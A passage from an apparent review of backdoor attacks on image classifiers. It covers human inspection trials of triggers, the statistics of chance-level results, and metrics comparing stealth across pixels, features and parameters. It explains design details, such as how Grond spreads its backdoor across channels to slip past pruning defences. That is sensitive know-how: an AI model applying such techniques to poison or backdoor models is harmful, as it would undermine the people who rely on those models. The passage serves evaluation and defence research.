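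Adding a control trigger made from randomly chosen DCT coefficients would show whether Grad-CAM helps to hide the attack. If the two triggers worked equally well and the Grad-CAM version was closer to the clean images, class features would be partly responsible for hiding the trigger.

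## What people notice when they inspect images

Researchers can test directly whether people see a trigger by showing them triggered images and asking. *Hide and Seek*, by Liu and colleagues, was the first large study to do this. Most other human tests are small trials in papers that present a new attack.

### Twenty attacks and three questionnaires

The study covers 20 published attacks, ten backdoors and ten methods for making adversarial examples. Some have several versions, which gives 23 in total. Liu and colleagues applied each version to six datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German road signs), ImageNet (photographs), MNIST-M (handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and SYNDIGIT (computer-generated digits). They scored the altered images with 24 metrics and then showed samples to people.

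The participants were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, because the researchers wanted people who resemble system administrators and users of machine learning. They returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 answers. Each questionnaire had 20 items and took one of three forms:

- Side by side: each item was a clean image next to its altered version, and the participant said whether the two looked identical. In 10% of the pairs they really were identical.
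- With examples: the participant first saw three clean images from one dataset, then judged 20 other images from it as benign or suspicious.
- Without examples: the same task, but with no clean images for reference.

The table shows how often participants said a pair differed or an image was suspicious. The row for whole-image transformations includes one adversarial attack that shifts colours. The other named rows contain only backdoors.

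| Images | Side by side | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| All altered images | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | about 90% |
| Whole-image transformations | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| TrojanNN square | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| WaNet | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the attacks are not stealthy to human eyes. In side-by-side comparisons, participants noticed 17 of the 23 versions more than 70% of the time. Patches were the least stealthy, and participants almost always noticed the TrojanNN square, a patch optimised to activate chosen neurons. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, was the hardest backdoor to notice in all three tests.

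People also often spotted backdoors that spread noise over the whole picture, with detection rates between 70% and 80%. This group includes the poisoned training images from the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, which have correct labels and are meant to pass as ordinary pictures. Noise from adversarial attacks was harder to see, with detection rates of 62.0% side by side and 49.4% with examples. According to *Hide and Seek*, backdoor noise is easier to see because a network has to learn the trigger as a strong feature, and noise strong enough for that is also strong enough for people to see.

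### Hits and false alarms

Examples helped participants tell altered images from clean ones. Participants with examples flagged 62.2% of altered images, and their rate for clean images was 49.7 percentage points lower. Those without examples flagged more of the altered images, 67.9%, but also almost twice as many clean ones, so the gap was only 44.2 points. Liu and colleagues say the higher detection rate refutes the common claim that people unfamiliar with a dataset are easier to fool, but they also observe that participants without examples were more suspicious of all images.

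Subtracting the rate at which participants flagged clean images also changes the result for WaNet. When participants had examples, they flagged 17.8% of warped images and 12.5% of clean ones, a gap of 5.3 points, so most of the flags on warped images probably reflected suspicion they would have had of any image. When they saw images side by side, the gap was 23 points.

Time and false alarms also limit what an inspector can do with a real training set. The median participant spent 66 seconds on 20 single images, or 3.3 seconds each. At that speed, someone would need about 46 hours to inspect CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If 150 of them were poisoned, an inspector with the average detection and false-alarm rates from the condition with examples would flag about 93 poisoned images and 6,200 clean ones.

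### The effect of image size and content

The 24 metrics ranked the attacks in much the same order on all six datasets, but people's rankings varied between datasets. Small patches were harder to notice on ImageNet photographs than on tiny images. A 4×4 square covers 1.6% of a 32×32 image and 0.03% of a 224×224 one. Blend and WaNet were also harder to notice in the larger images.

Participants found noise hardest to see in detailed images. On SYNDIGIT, where the images show a simple digit on a plain background, they spotted most attacks regardless of the trigger. SSIM follows a similar pattern, penalising the same noise far more in a uniform sky than in grass.

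The dataset also affected false alarms. Participants flagged 30.3% of clean MNIST-M images with examples and 48.8% without, because digits pasted onto scraps of photographs already look odd. For ImageNet, the rate stayed below 5.5% in all three tests. A trigger can therefore go unnoticed in a dataset that already looks strange, even if the trigger is not subtle.

How the questionnaires displayed the images may explain part of the size effect. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images to four times their original width and height but shrank ImageNet pictures to 200×200. Enlarging makes single pixels visible, while shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine noise.

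### Which metrics tracked human judgement

Liu and colleagues ranked the attacks by each metric and by people's detection rate, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. In the table below, 1 means that attacks with a larger measured change were always noticed more often. The signs for PSNR and SSIM are reversed to match. SAM, the spectral angle mapper, treats the original and altered colours as vectors and measures the angle between them.

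| Metric | Side by side | With examples | Without examples | Noise attacks only, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| $\ell_0$ | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 |

When people could see the original, 11 of the 24 metrics had correlations above 0.7 in absolute value, but none did when people couldn't see it, as one would expect of paired scores.

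PSNR and human inspection can rank triggers differently. The Instagram filter has the worst PSNR of all 23 versions, at 12.6 dB, compared with 25.2 dB for the BadNets patch. Yet people without the original noticed the filter only about a third of the time and patches about 90% of the time. The number of changed pixels, $\ell_0$, is negatively correlated with detection, because patches change few pixels and are easy to see.

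Among noise attacks alone, the metrics correlated well with what people noticed, even when people could not see the original. These attacks all make the same kind of change at different strengths, and PSNR measures strength. For patches and whole-image transformations, the correlations were weak. PSNR can therefore help to choose between two strengths of one noise trigger, but it is a poor guide to whether a patch is better hidden than a warp.

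In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues also judge that changes of up to 8 levels per pixel are too strong to go unnoticed, which gives a rough idea of how faint noise has to be. Changing every pixel by 8 levels gives a PSNR of about 30 dB, the threshold Lin and colleagues chose for *IU*. The *IU* triggers may be somewhat less noticeable than this suggests, because they are applied to large photographs, where noise is harder to see.

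### The attacks that *Hide and Seek* leaves out

The newest backdoor in the study is from 2021. BppAttack, DUBA, LADDER, Narcissus, the 3S-Attack and the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues all appeared too late, or nearly too late, to be included. The study also omits some attacks that already existed, including ISSBA and FTrojan, so it tests no trigger built from chosen frequencies. It cites *LIRA* (2021), whose learned noise trigger reportedly passed a human inspection test, but does not test that attack.

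When such triggers have been tested on people, the teams that designed them have usually run the tests. *Megatron* (2024), an attack on vision transformers, used such a test to decide how transparent its trigger should be. The tests of WaNet, BppAttack and InvLBA are described in enough detail to examine.

### WaNet and BppAttack on road signs

Nguyen and Tran took 25 road-sign images from GTSRB, made a warped copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained the attack to 40 people, who then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers in total. They repeated the procedure for four older triggers. Wang and colleagues later ran the same test with 40 people and added BppAttack.

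Both papers report "fooling rates", the percentage of wrong answers. The table converts them into the share of images that participants flagged, to make them easier to compare with *Hide and Seek*.

| Test | Trigger | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 92.6% |
| Nguyen and Tran | WaNet | 61.4% | 17.4% | 72.0% |
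| Wang and colleagues | Patch | 95.8% | 5.9% | 95.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | WaNet | 58.0% | 21.8% | 68.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | BppAttack | 49.3% | 48.1% | 50.6% |

Wang and colleagues report an overall error rate of 30.9% for WaNet, but their separate error rates for triggered and clean images average 31.9%. The 68.1% given above is 100% minus that average.

Participants clearly did better than guessing at telling warped images from clean ones, with 72% of 2,000 answers correct. They called 82.6% of the clean signs genuine, so if they had been unable to see the warp, they would have called about 82.6% of the warped signs genuine too. They called only 38.6% of the warped signs genuine. Nguyen and Tran describe that figure as "not far away" from the 50% expected from random selection, a comparison that makes the warp look better hidden than it was.

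The gap between warped and clean images was 44 points here and 5 points in *Hide and Seek* with examples. Road signs probably account for some of this difference, because people know their shapes. The two warped signs participants caught most often were a circle that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Participants also knew they were looking for a warp, and the 50 images included the original of every warped sign.

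BppAttack did much better. Participants flagged triggered and clean images at almost the same rate, as they would if they were guessing. The result is more convincing because people caught about 95% of the patches in the same kind of test, so the task itself was not too hard. The result does not apply to a coarser palette, such as the one Yin and colleagues may have used in their comparison.

### InvLBA: one poisoned image among five

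In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider developers who enlarge a small training set with generated images. Their attack, InvLBA, keeps the labels correct and adds its trigger to the compressed representation inside an image generator, partway through generation. The remaining steps then tend to smooth the trigger into the picture.

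One paper describes its human test as following WaNet's protocol, but the task is different. Participants had to pick out the one poisoned image among five. Someone who guesses is wrong 80% of the time, so a fooling rate of 80% in this test is equivalent to 50% in WaNet's, since both are the rates expected from guessing. Because participants had to choose one image, the result also doesn't depend on how suspicious they are.

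Xiang and colleagues briefed 20 participants on what triggers typically look like and prepared 200 groups of images for each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Fooling rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000 images) | 80.78% | 98.27% |
| ImageNet (1,000 images from ten classes) | 80.43% | 72.44% |
| Cars (196 car models) | 79.45% | 39.91% |

All three fooling rates are close to 80%. The backdoor worked well on the first two datasets but failed more than half the time on Cars, so hiding the trigger well matters less there. Xiang and colleagues also note that generated images have their own flaws, which make triggers harder to identify. The same trigger might be easier to spot in ordinary photographs.

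### How much a chance result rules out

Even if nobody can see a trigger, the measured rate will differ a little from chance. For $n$ independent answers and a chance rate $p$, about 95% of results fall within

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If all 20 participants judged all 200 groups, each dataset has 4,000 answers and the range is 80% ± 1.2 points. The three published rates are consistent with this, since each matches a whole number of answers out of 4,000 after rounding, and all three fall within the range. With 50 answers, the range would be ± 11 points.

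These ranges can be turned into a limit on how many triggers people really saw. Suppose participants see the trigger in a share $d$ of the groups and guess in the rest. Their share of correct answers is then

$$c = d + \frac{1-d}{5}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{c - 0.2}{0.8}$$

On Cars, $c$ was 20.55%, with a 95% interval reaching about 21.8%, so participants could have seen the trigger in at most about 2% of the groups. With only 50 answers and a result exactly at chance, that limit would be about 14%, which is far too high to support a claim that the trigger is invisible.

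But 200 answers from one person are not independent. Some people have sharper eyes or take more care, and their answers resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the range widens by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 200 answers per person, a correlation of 0.01 between the same person's answers widens the margin of error from ± 1.2 points to ± 2.1, and a correlation of 0.05 widens it to ± 4.1. Everyone also judged the same images, which adds further uncertainty.

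An average can also hide one good observer. If 19 participants guessed and the twentieth found the poisoned image in 40% of the groups, twice the chance rate, the overall fooling rate would be 79%, still within the range expected from guessing for 4,000 independent answers. Results for each participant would show whether anyone did better than chance, which matters because a defender could hire that person to inspect images.

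In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain why failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. They study adversarial examples, but the same statistics apply to backdoor triggers. An ordinary test starts by assuming that people see no difference, so a small or careless study can easily miss a real one and seem to confirm the assumption. They recommend an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference still counts as negligible, and claim invisibility only if the data rule out anything larger.

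In one study, 346 people rated real and altered photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). A mean difference of up to 0.2 between the two sets of ratings counted as negligible, and none of the six attacks tested met this standard. The statistical model allowed for differences between people and between images.

One could apply the same approach to InvLBA by treating any fooling rate between 78% and 82% as negligibly different from chance. If the 4,000 answers were independent, the 90% interval used in this test would be about ±1.0 points, and all three datasets would pass. A correlation of 0.01 between answers would widen the interval to ±1.8 points, and none of the datasets would pass.

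Very small tests cannot show whether people tend to notice a trigger. For *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), which hides triggers in text, six doctoral students looked for one poisoned sentence among 100, and two found it. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and the paper rightly draws no conclusion.

### Attention, training, time and zoom

Inattentive participants make every trigger look invisible. Liu and colleagues first tried to run the side-by-side test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid for 200 questionnaires and got almost random answers. Workers reported a difference in about half of the identical pairs and about half of the pairs of completely different pictures. If the only criterion had been whether people beat chance, even the completely different pictures would have counted as indistinguishable.

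A chance result therefore needs evidence that the participants could have noticed something. Fazlija and colleagues check colour vision, understanding and attention, and these checks removed 38 of the 128 people invited to their first experiment. The BppAttack test includes the visible patches for comparison. Xiang and colleagues describe neither attention checks nor a visible trigger. If the same 20 people judged all three datasets, each looked at 3,000 images, and any who tired and started guessing would have pushed the result towards 80%.

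Training people helps most when it is specific. Someone who knows that the trigger is a warp can check the edges of a sign, but someone given only a general briefing on backdoors wouldn't know to look there. Participants in all these tests also knew they were looking for altered images, which made up half of the set for WaNet and a fifth for InvLBA. Someone looking through a training set with 0.3% poisoned images has much less reason to stay alert.

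Viewing time and zoom affect how much detail people can see. Participants in *Hide and Seek* spent about 4.6 seconds on each pair, and might have noticed more with more time. On a typical desktop monitor, a 32×32 image at its original size is less than a centimetre wide, so few triggers would be visible. An investigator who suspects an attack can enlarge an image or increase its contrast until faint noise shows. A human test therefore measures how visible a trigger is under one set of viewing conditions.

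### The label as a clue

None of these tests measured what people notice when they see an image together with its label. In a dirty-label attack, the wrong label is the easiest clue, because anyone can see that a truck is not a bird without the original image, a zoom or any training. *Hide and Seek* notes that, for this reason, conventional poisoning attacks never assumed that their training images would pass inspection. Xiang and colleagues and *Megatron* cite the visible mismatch as an argument for clean-label attacks.

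How quickly someone would find a wrong label depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, drawn evenly from all ten classes, and labels every poisoned image "bird". The bird folder then contains 5,000 real birds and 4,500 mislabeled images, and anyone who opens it will see the problem. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the folder contains only 135 mislabeled images, or about one in 38. A person who looks at 100 random images from that folder still has a 93% chance of seeing at least one. Checking 100 images for each of the ten labels would take about an hour at the pace of the *Hide and Seek* participants.

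Ordinary labeling mistakes make poisoned images somewhat harder to spot. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in ten image datasets are wrong, which is eleven times the 0.3% poisoning rate, so one wrong label doesn't prove an attack. Several unrelated objects with the same wrong label are much more suspicious, because honest mistakes tend to involve classes that look alike.

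The clue disappears if the victim never sees the training data, as with WaNet and BppAttack, where the attacker trains the model. When the model is in use, a person who sees its prediction next to the image gets a similar clue, but nobody is there to notice it if the system runs unattended.

The 3S-Attack has no such protection, because its attacker supplies the training data. Yin and colleagues suggest that the attacker could post poisoned images online for victims to collect. A victim who keeps the attacker's labels can find the wrong ones by inspecting the images, while one who relabels the images by hand would correct them, and the network would then learn to ignore the trigger.

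Yin and colleagues write that their poisoned images evade human perception, but they base this on PSNR and SSIM and report no human trial. Their PSNR is below 36 dB on every dataset except MNIST. In *Hide and Seek*, participants comparing images side by side noticed the faintest adversarial noise 23.3% of the time, and its average PSNR was 44.3 dB. The 3S trigger is a different kind of pattern, so people may find it easier or harder to see than noise of the same strength. On MNIST its PSNR reaches 46.0 dB, but the trigger lies on a plain black background, where people notice small changes most easily.

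## Do the measures of stealth agree?

WaNet's warp is hard to see, yet its poisoned images form a fairly distinct group among the model's features. In a study accepted by the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Tajalli and colleagues examined whether such cases are exceptions by scoring the same backdoored models with 16 metrics and comparing the rankings. If all the metrics measured a single property, stealth, the rankings would be roughly the same.

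They ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BppAttack, Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend, Narcissus, DFBA, DFST, which restyles the whole picture, and Grond, which tries to hide the backdoor in the network's weights. They ran each attack at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%, except DFBA, which needs no poisoned data. This produced 76 ResNet-18 models, four of them for DFBA. They repeated parts of the study on VGG16 and ViT-Small.

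Ten of the metrics work in what Tajalli and colleagues call input space, comparing the pixels of clean and triggered images. Three others, the silhouette score, CDBI and DSWD, measure feature space. The last three concern the model's parameters.

### Footprints in the model's parameters

A network stores a backdoor in its parameters, the weights that training adjusts. In a convolutional layer, the weights form channels, and each channel responds to one pattern and produces one feature map. If only a few channels carry the backdoor, a defender can remove it by deleting them.

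Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced two ways to look for such channels. Channel sensitivity (UCLC) is an upper limit on how much a channel's output can change when the picture changes by one unit. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, it is

$$\mathrm{UCLC}_k^{(l)} = \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a change. A defender can compute this from the weights alone.

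Trigger-activated change (TAC) is how much the channel's output actually changes when someone adds the trigger:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \lVert F_k(x) - F_k(T(x))\rVert_2$$

where $F_k(x)$ is the channel's output for image $x$, $T$ adds the trigger and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of test images. Only someone who has the trigger can compute TAC, so it is a research tool and not a defence.

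Tajalli and colleagues combine the two in the TAC–UCLC product (TUP):

$$\mathrm{TUP}_k = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_k^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_k^{\text{clean}}}\cdot \mathrm{UCLC}_k$$

Dividing by a clean network's response is meant to stop a large trigger from scoring badly just because of its size. The paper describes a channel with a high TUP as one that responds to the trigger and strongly influences the output. But the UCLC formula contains only the weights leading up to the channel, so it measures the channel's sensitivity to the image, not its influence on later layers.

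TUP, like PSNR, involves averaging, which can hide a concentrated change. DFBA puts its backdoor in one channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, its TAC, the highest value in the final convolutional layer, is 413, while no other attack exceeds 14.3. But its TUP, an average over that layer's 512 channels, is only 10.2, compared with 16.2 for BadNets and 21.0 for BppAttack at 5% poisoning.

### How the rankings compare

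Tajalli and colleagues reversed metrics such as PSNR so that a higher value always meant a larger footprint. They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and ignore the metrics' units. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

Four of the CIFAR-10 models with 5% poisoning show how this works. Rank 1 is the smallest footprint:

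| Trigger | PSNR | Rank by PSNR | TUP | Rank by TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 40.5 dB | 1 | 21.0 | 4 |
| WaNet | 31.5 dB | 2 | 9.30 | 2 |
| BadNets | 25.8 dB | 3 | 16.2 | 3 |
| Blend | 21.0 dB | 4 | 3.68 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so $\rho$ is −0.8. BppAttack changes the pixels least and has the largest footprint in the parameters, while Blend does the reverse.

The averages over all metrics and models are less extreme. The table gives the average for each dataset, then the pooled average, which treats all 76 models as one sample. The 95% intervals are for the pooled averages.

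| Metrics compared | Within datasets | Pooled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

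Tajalli and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole attacks, because models made with the same attack share a trigger and much of their code, so 76 models provide less information than 76 independent observations would. They repeated the following procedure 2,000 times: draw ten attacks at random, with repeats allowed, include every model made with each one, and recompute the averages.

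Three intervals include zero: parameter with parameter, input with feature, and input with parameter. The evidence therefore does not establish that triggers with small pixel changes generally leave larger traces in the parameters. It does show that metrics agree more within a space than across spaces, with an average gap of 0.50 (interval 0.28 to 0.62).

Some of the agreement within spaces is automatic. PSNR and MSE always give the same ranking. The silhouette score and CDBI use the same two-dimensional map of the features, and their pooled correlation is 0.89. TUP is calculated partly from TAC and UCLC. When Tajalli and colleagues left out PSNR, CDBI and TUP, the gap fell to 0.35, but its interval of 0.09 to 0.52 still excluded zero.

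Without TUP, little agreement remains among the parameter metrics. The pooled correlation between UCLC and TAC is +0.05. Zheng and colleagues reported a strong correlation between them, but they compared channels within a BadNets network, whereas Tajalli and colleagues compare whole models. Tajalli and colleagues also take the maximum UCLC over all layers but measure TAC in the final convolutional layer, so the two values for a model can describe different channels.

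Random variation in training weakens the correlations too. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with different random seeds, UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%. The UCLC rankings from different seeds had an average Kendall correlation of −0.07, so the order in one run was almost no help in predicting the order in the next. Kendall's measure also runs from −1 to 1, but it is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. The TUP ranking of the four attacks was the same every time.

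Feature and parameter metrics correlate positively, perhaps partly because they measure nearly the same thing. ResNet-18 averages each feature map of its final convolutional layer to get one of its 512 features. TAC measures how the trigger changes those maps just before the averaging. It counts as a parameter metric, but a defender with only the weights could not compute it.

### Small triggers and strong responses

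The study's title, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, suggests that fainter triggers leave larger traces inside the model. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens because the network needs a stronger internal response to turn a very small change in the pixels into a different label.

They tested 12 attacks against defences that repair a model by pruning channels or by fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, averaged over four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods:

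| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blend | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

The repairs almost completely removed WaNet and BppAttack, which had the highest PSNR of these seven attacks when Tajalli and colleagues measured them, while the cruder BadNets and Blend survived better. This fits the proposed explanation, though a repair can also fail for other reasons. Grond's trigger is also faint, but its attacker trains the network to resist such repairs. Results also depend on the implementation, since Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of only 53.9% for Adap-Blend on the same dataset, network and poisoning rate, without any defence.

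The strongest relation between metrics from different spaces is the negative one between $\ell_1$ and TUP, with an interval of −0.80 to −0.47. Part of it may come from the TUP formula. Suppose a channel's output in the backdoored network has to change by 6 to switch the label, whichever trigger is used. In a clean network, the channel's output might change by 3 for a strong overlay and by 0.5 for a faint trigger. The ratio in TUP would then be 2 for the overlay and 12 for the faint trigger. The formula cannot be the whole explanation, because TAC has no such ratio and is also higher for BppAttack (8.50) and WaNet (10.7) than for Blend (3.05) on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning.

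### The best attack in each space

Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks by converting each score into a percentile within its dataset and averaging the percentiles for each space. A value of 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 is the largest.

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
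| BppAttack | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. Grond is the most balanced, and its worst percentile across the three spaces is 0.42. The percentiles are relative to these ten attacks, so adding another attack could change them all.

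Failed backdoors could distort such a ranking because they often leave small traces. Tajalli and colleagues repeated the ranking without the 15 models whose ASR was below 60%, and then without all 25 below 80%. The same three attacks still ranked highest both times. With the 60% limit, the pooled correlation between input and parameter metrics fell from −0.24 to −0.32, though its interval still included zero. Failed backdoors therefore do not explain the disagreement.

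However, Adap-Patch and Grond each have only one model above the 80% limit. The Adap-Patch model is the one for CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poisoning. At that rate on CIFAR-10, Narcissus has a better silhouette score and CDBI, a nearly equal DSWD and a higher ASR. Adap-Patch keeps its lead because the ranking compares its one remaining model with an average over five Narcissus models, some with much higher poisoning rates. Its lead in feature space is therefore weaker than the stable ranking suggests.

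When Tajalli and colleagues retrained this Adap-Patch model, every run beat the 28 comparison models in both CDBI and silhouette score. They retrained the Grond model in the same way, and every version had better UCLC and TUP than the comparison models. For DSWD and TAC, the results overlapped with those of the comparison models. The comparison models came only from BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, so the test did not include Narcissus.

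Attacks with the smallest feature and parameter footprints tend to be weaker. The model with the smallest feature footprint, Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.6%. This trade-off is almost absent in input space, where BppAttack and DFBA combine small footprints with an ASR close to 100%.

The feature rankings also depend on the network. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ResNet-18 and VGG16, but 0.35 for ResNet-18 and ViT-Small. WaNet and BppAttack largely failed on ViT-Small, with ASRs of 22.1% and 3.5%. The study has no parameter results for ViT-Small because UCLC and TAC rely on convolutional channels.

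### Grond and the metric it optimises

Grond's attacker controls training and supplies the finished model. Xu, Koffas and colleagues use a separate classifier to compute one faint noise pattern that makes pictures more likely to be classified as the target class. They add this pattern to training images of that class, so the labels stay correct. On CIFAR-10 the pattern changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

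After each pass through the training data, their program computes the UCLC of every channel. If a channel's value is too far above the average for its layer, the program replaces the channel's weights with the layer's average weights. Setting them to zero instead stopped the training from converging. Over many passes, these replacements spread the backdoor across many channels.

Grond's low UCLC therefore results directly from its training, which also partly explains its low TUP. Two of its designers, Xu and Picek, also co-wrote the comparison that ranks it first. The defence results are more independent evidence, because several of the defences that Grond survived do not use UCLC.

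A backdoored network's UCLC can also be abnormally low. Tajalli and colleagues give the ideal value as 0, but their clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has a UCLC of 6.09. BadNets at 5% poisoning has 6.59, while Grond has 3.60. Measured as a difference from clean behaviour, Grond's footprint is therefore larger than that of BadNets. An auditor who knew the usual range for such networks might find Grond's low value suspicious. This would not work on Tiny-ImageNet, where Grond's 4.33 is close to the clean network's 4.19.

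Grond's poisoned training images are also easy to find when the poisoning rate is high. The defence CT, which trains on the suspect data together with randomly labelled clean images, found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images at 5% poisoning and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. At 0.3% it found only 29 of 150. CT needs the training data, so a buyer who receives only the finished model cannot run it.

### Why escaping a defence is not the definition

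Many attack papers call an attack stealthy if it evades a list of defences. Tajalli and colleagues reject this definition because a defence can miss traces that a later one may find. Defences also differ in what they can access and in their thresholds. A backdoor that barely worked to begin with can look easy to remove.

The results of Xu, Koffas and colleagues show that whether an attack seems stealthy in parameter space can depend on which defence researchers test. Adap-Blend kept an ASR of 99.6% after CLP, the method by Zheng and colleagues that prunes channels with a high UCLC, but another pruning method, RNP, cut the ASR to 1.6%. Comparing results across papers is harder still. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, that differences in method prevent fair comparisons.

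Tajalli and colleagues used defences only to check whether the footprints matter in practice. They ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They used regression to remove the part of each footprint metric and defence result that the dataset and the original ASR could predict, then correlated what was left.

Metrics were most strongly associated with defences that examine the same kind of evidence: input metrics with defences that reconstruct triggers, feature metrics with detectors of poisoned samples, and parameter metrics with pruning and repair. No metric predicted the results of all the defences. Some of these associations are unsurprising, since CLP selects channels by UCLC, but they suggest that defenders can exploit some of the measured differences.

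### What a paper should report

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation state the threat model, poisoning rate, benign accuracy and ASR, and then give evidence for each space:

- Input space: a pixel metric and a perceptual one, where possible.
- Feature space: a score for the overall separation of clean and poisoned images, plus one such as CDBI if poisoned images may split by their original class.
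- Parameter space: a measure of the response to the trigger and one of influence on later layers, if the evaluator can inspect the weights.

A paper that claims stealth in general should report at least one metric from each space, and a paper that makes a narrower claim should name the space it concerns. Papers that report input metrics should also state the image size and whether the trigger is the training or the test version.

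The template would be more useful if it also included values for clean models, as Grond's UCLC shows. To measure influence on later layers, researchers would need a metric other than UCLC, such as one based on the weights that leave a channel.

### The missing frequency space

The three spaces in this study are not the three in which Yin and colleagues say their 3S-Attack is hidden:

| What is compared | Tajalli and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
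|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Input space | Spatial domain |
| Frequency spectrum | – | Spectral domain |
| Internal activations | Feature space | Semantic domain |
| Weights and channels | Parameter space | – |

The study does not include the 3S-Attack or any attack designed around image frequencies, such as FTrojan, FIBA, DUBA and LADDER. Its finding that no attack leads in all three spaces therefore does not directly test the 3S-Attack's claim.

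One of its input metrics, SAM, doesn't measure spatial frequencies, despite having "spectral" in its full name. It only compares the proportions of red, green and blue in each pixel. Making one pixel 10% brighter and the next 10% darker creates the finest possible pattern, yet SAM stays at zero because those proportions are unchanged.

The other is pHash, short for perceptual hash, which does use the DCT. The software repository MetaCPAN describes the usual procedure. A program shrinks the picture to 32×32 pixels, keeps only the brightness, applies the DCT and turns the 8×8 lowest-frequency coefficients into 64 bits. Two pictures are similar if few bits differ. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) gives the score as a percentage,

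$$S = \left(1 - \frac{h}{64}\right)\times 100\%$$

where $h$ is the number of differing bits.

pHash thus discards 960 of the 1,024 coefficients, including all the fine detail in which Zeng and colleagues found traces of older triggers. In a 32×32 picture, the FTrojan attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues changes coefficients $(15,15)$ and $(31,31)$ of the two colour channels. pHash discards both coefficients, and it ignores colour anyway.

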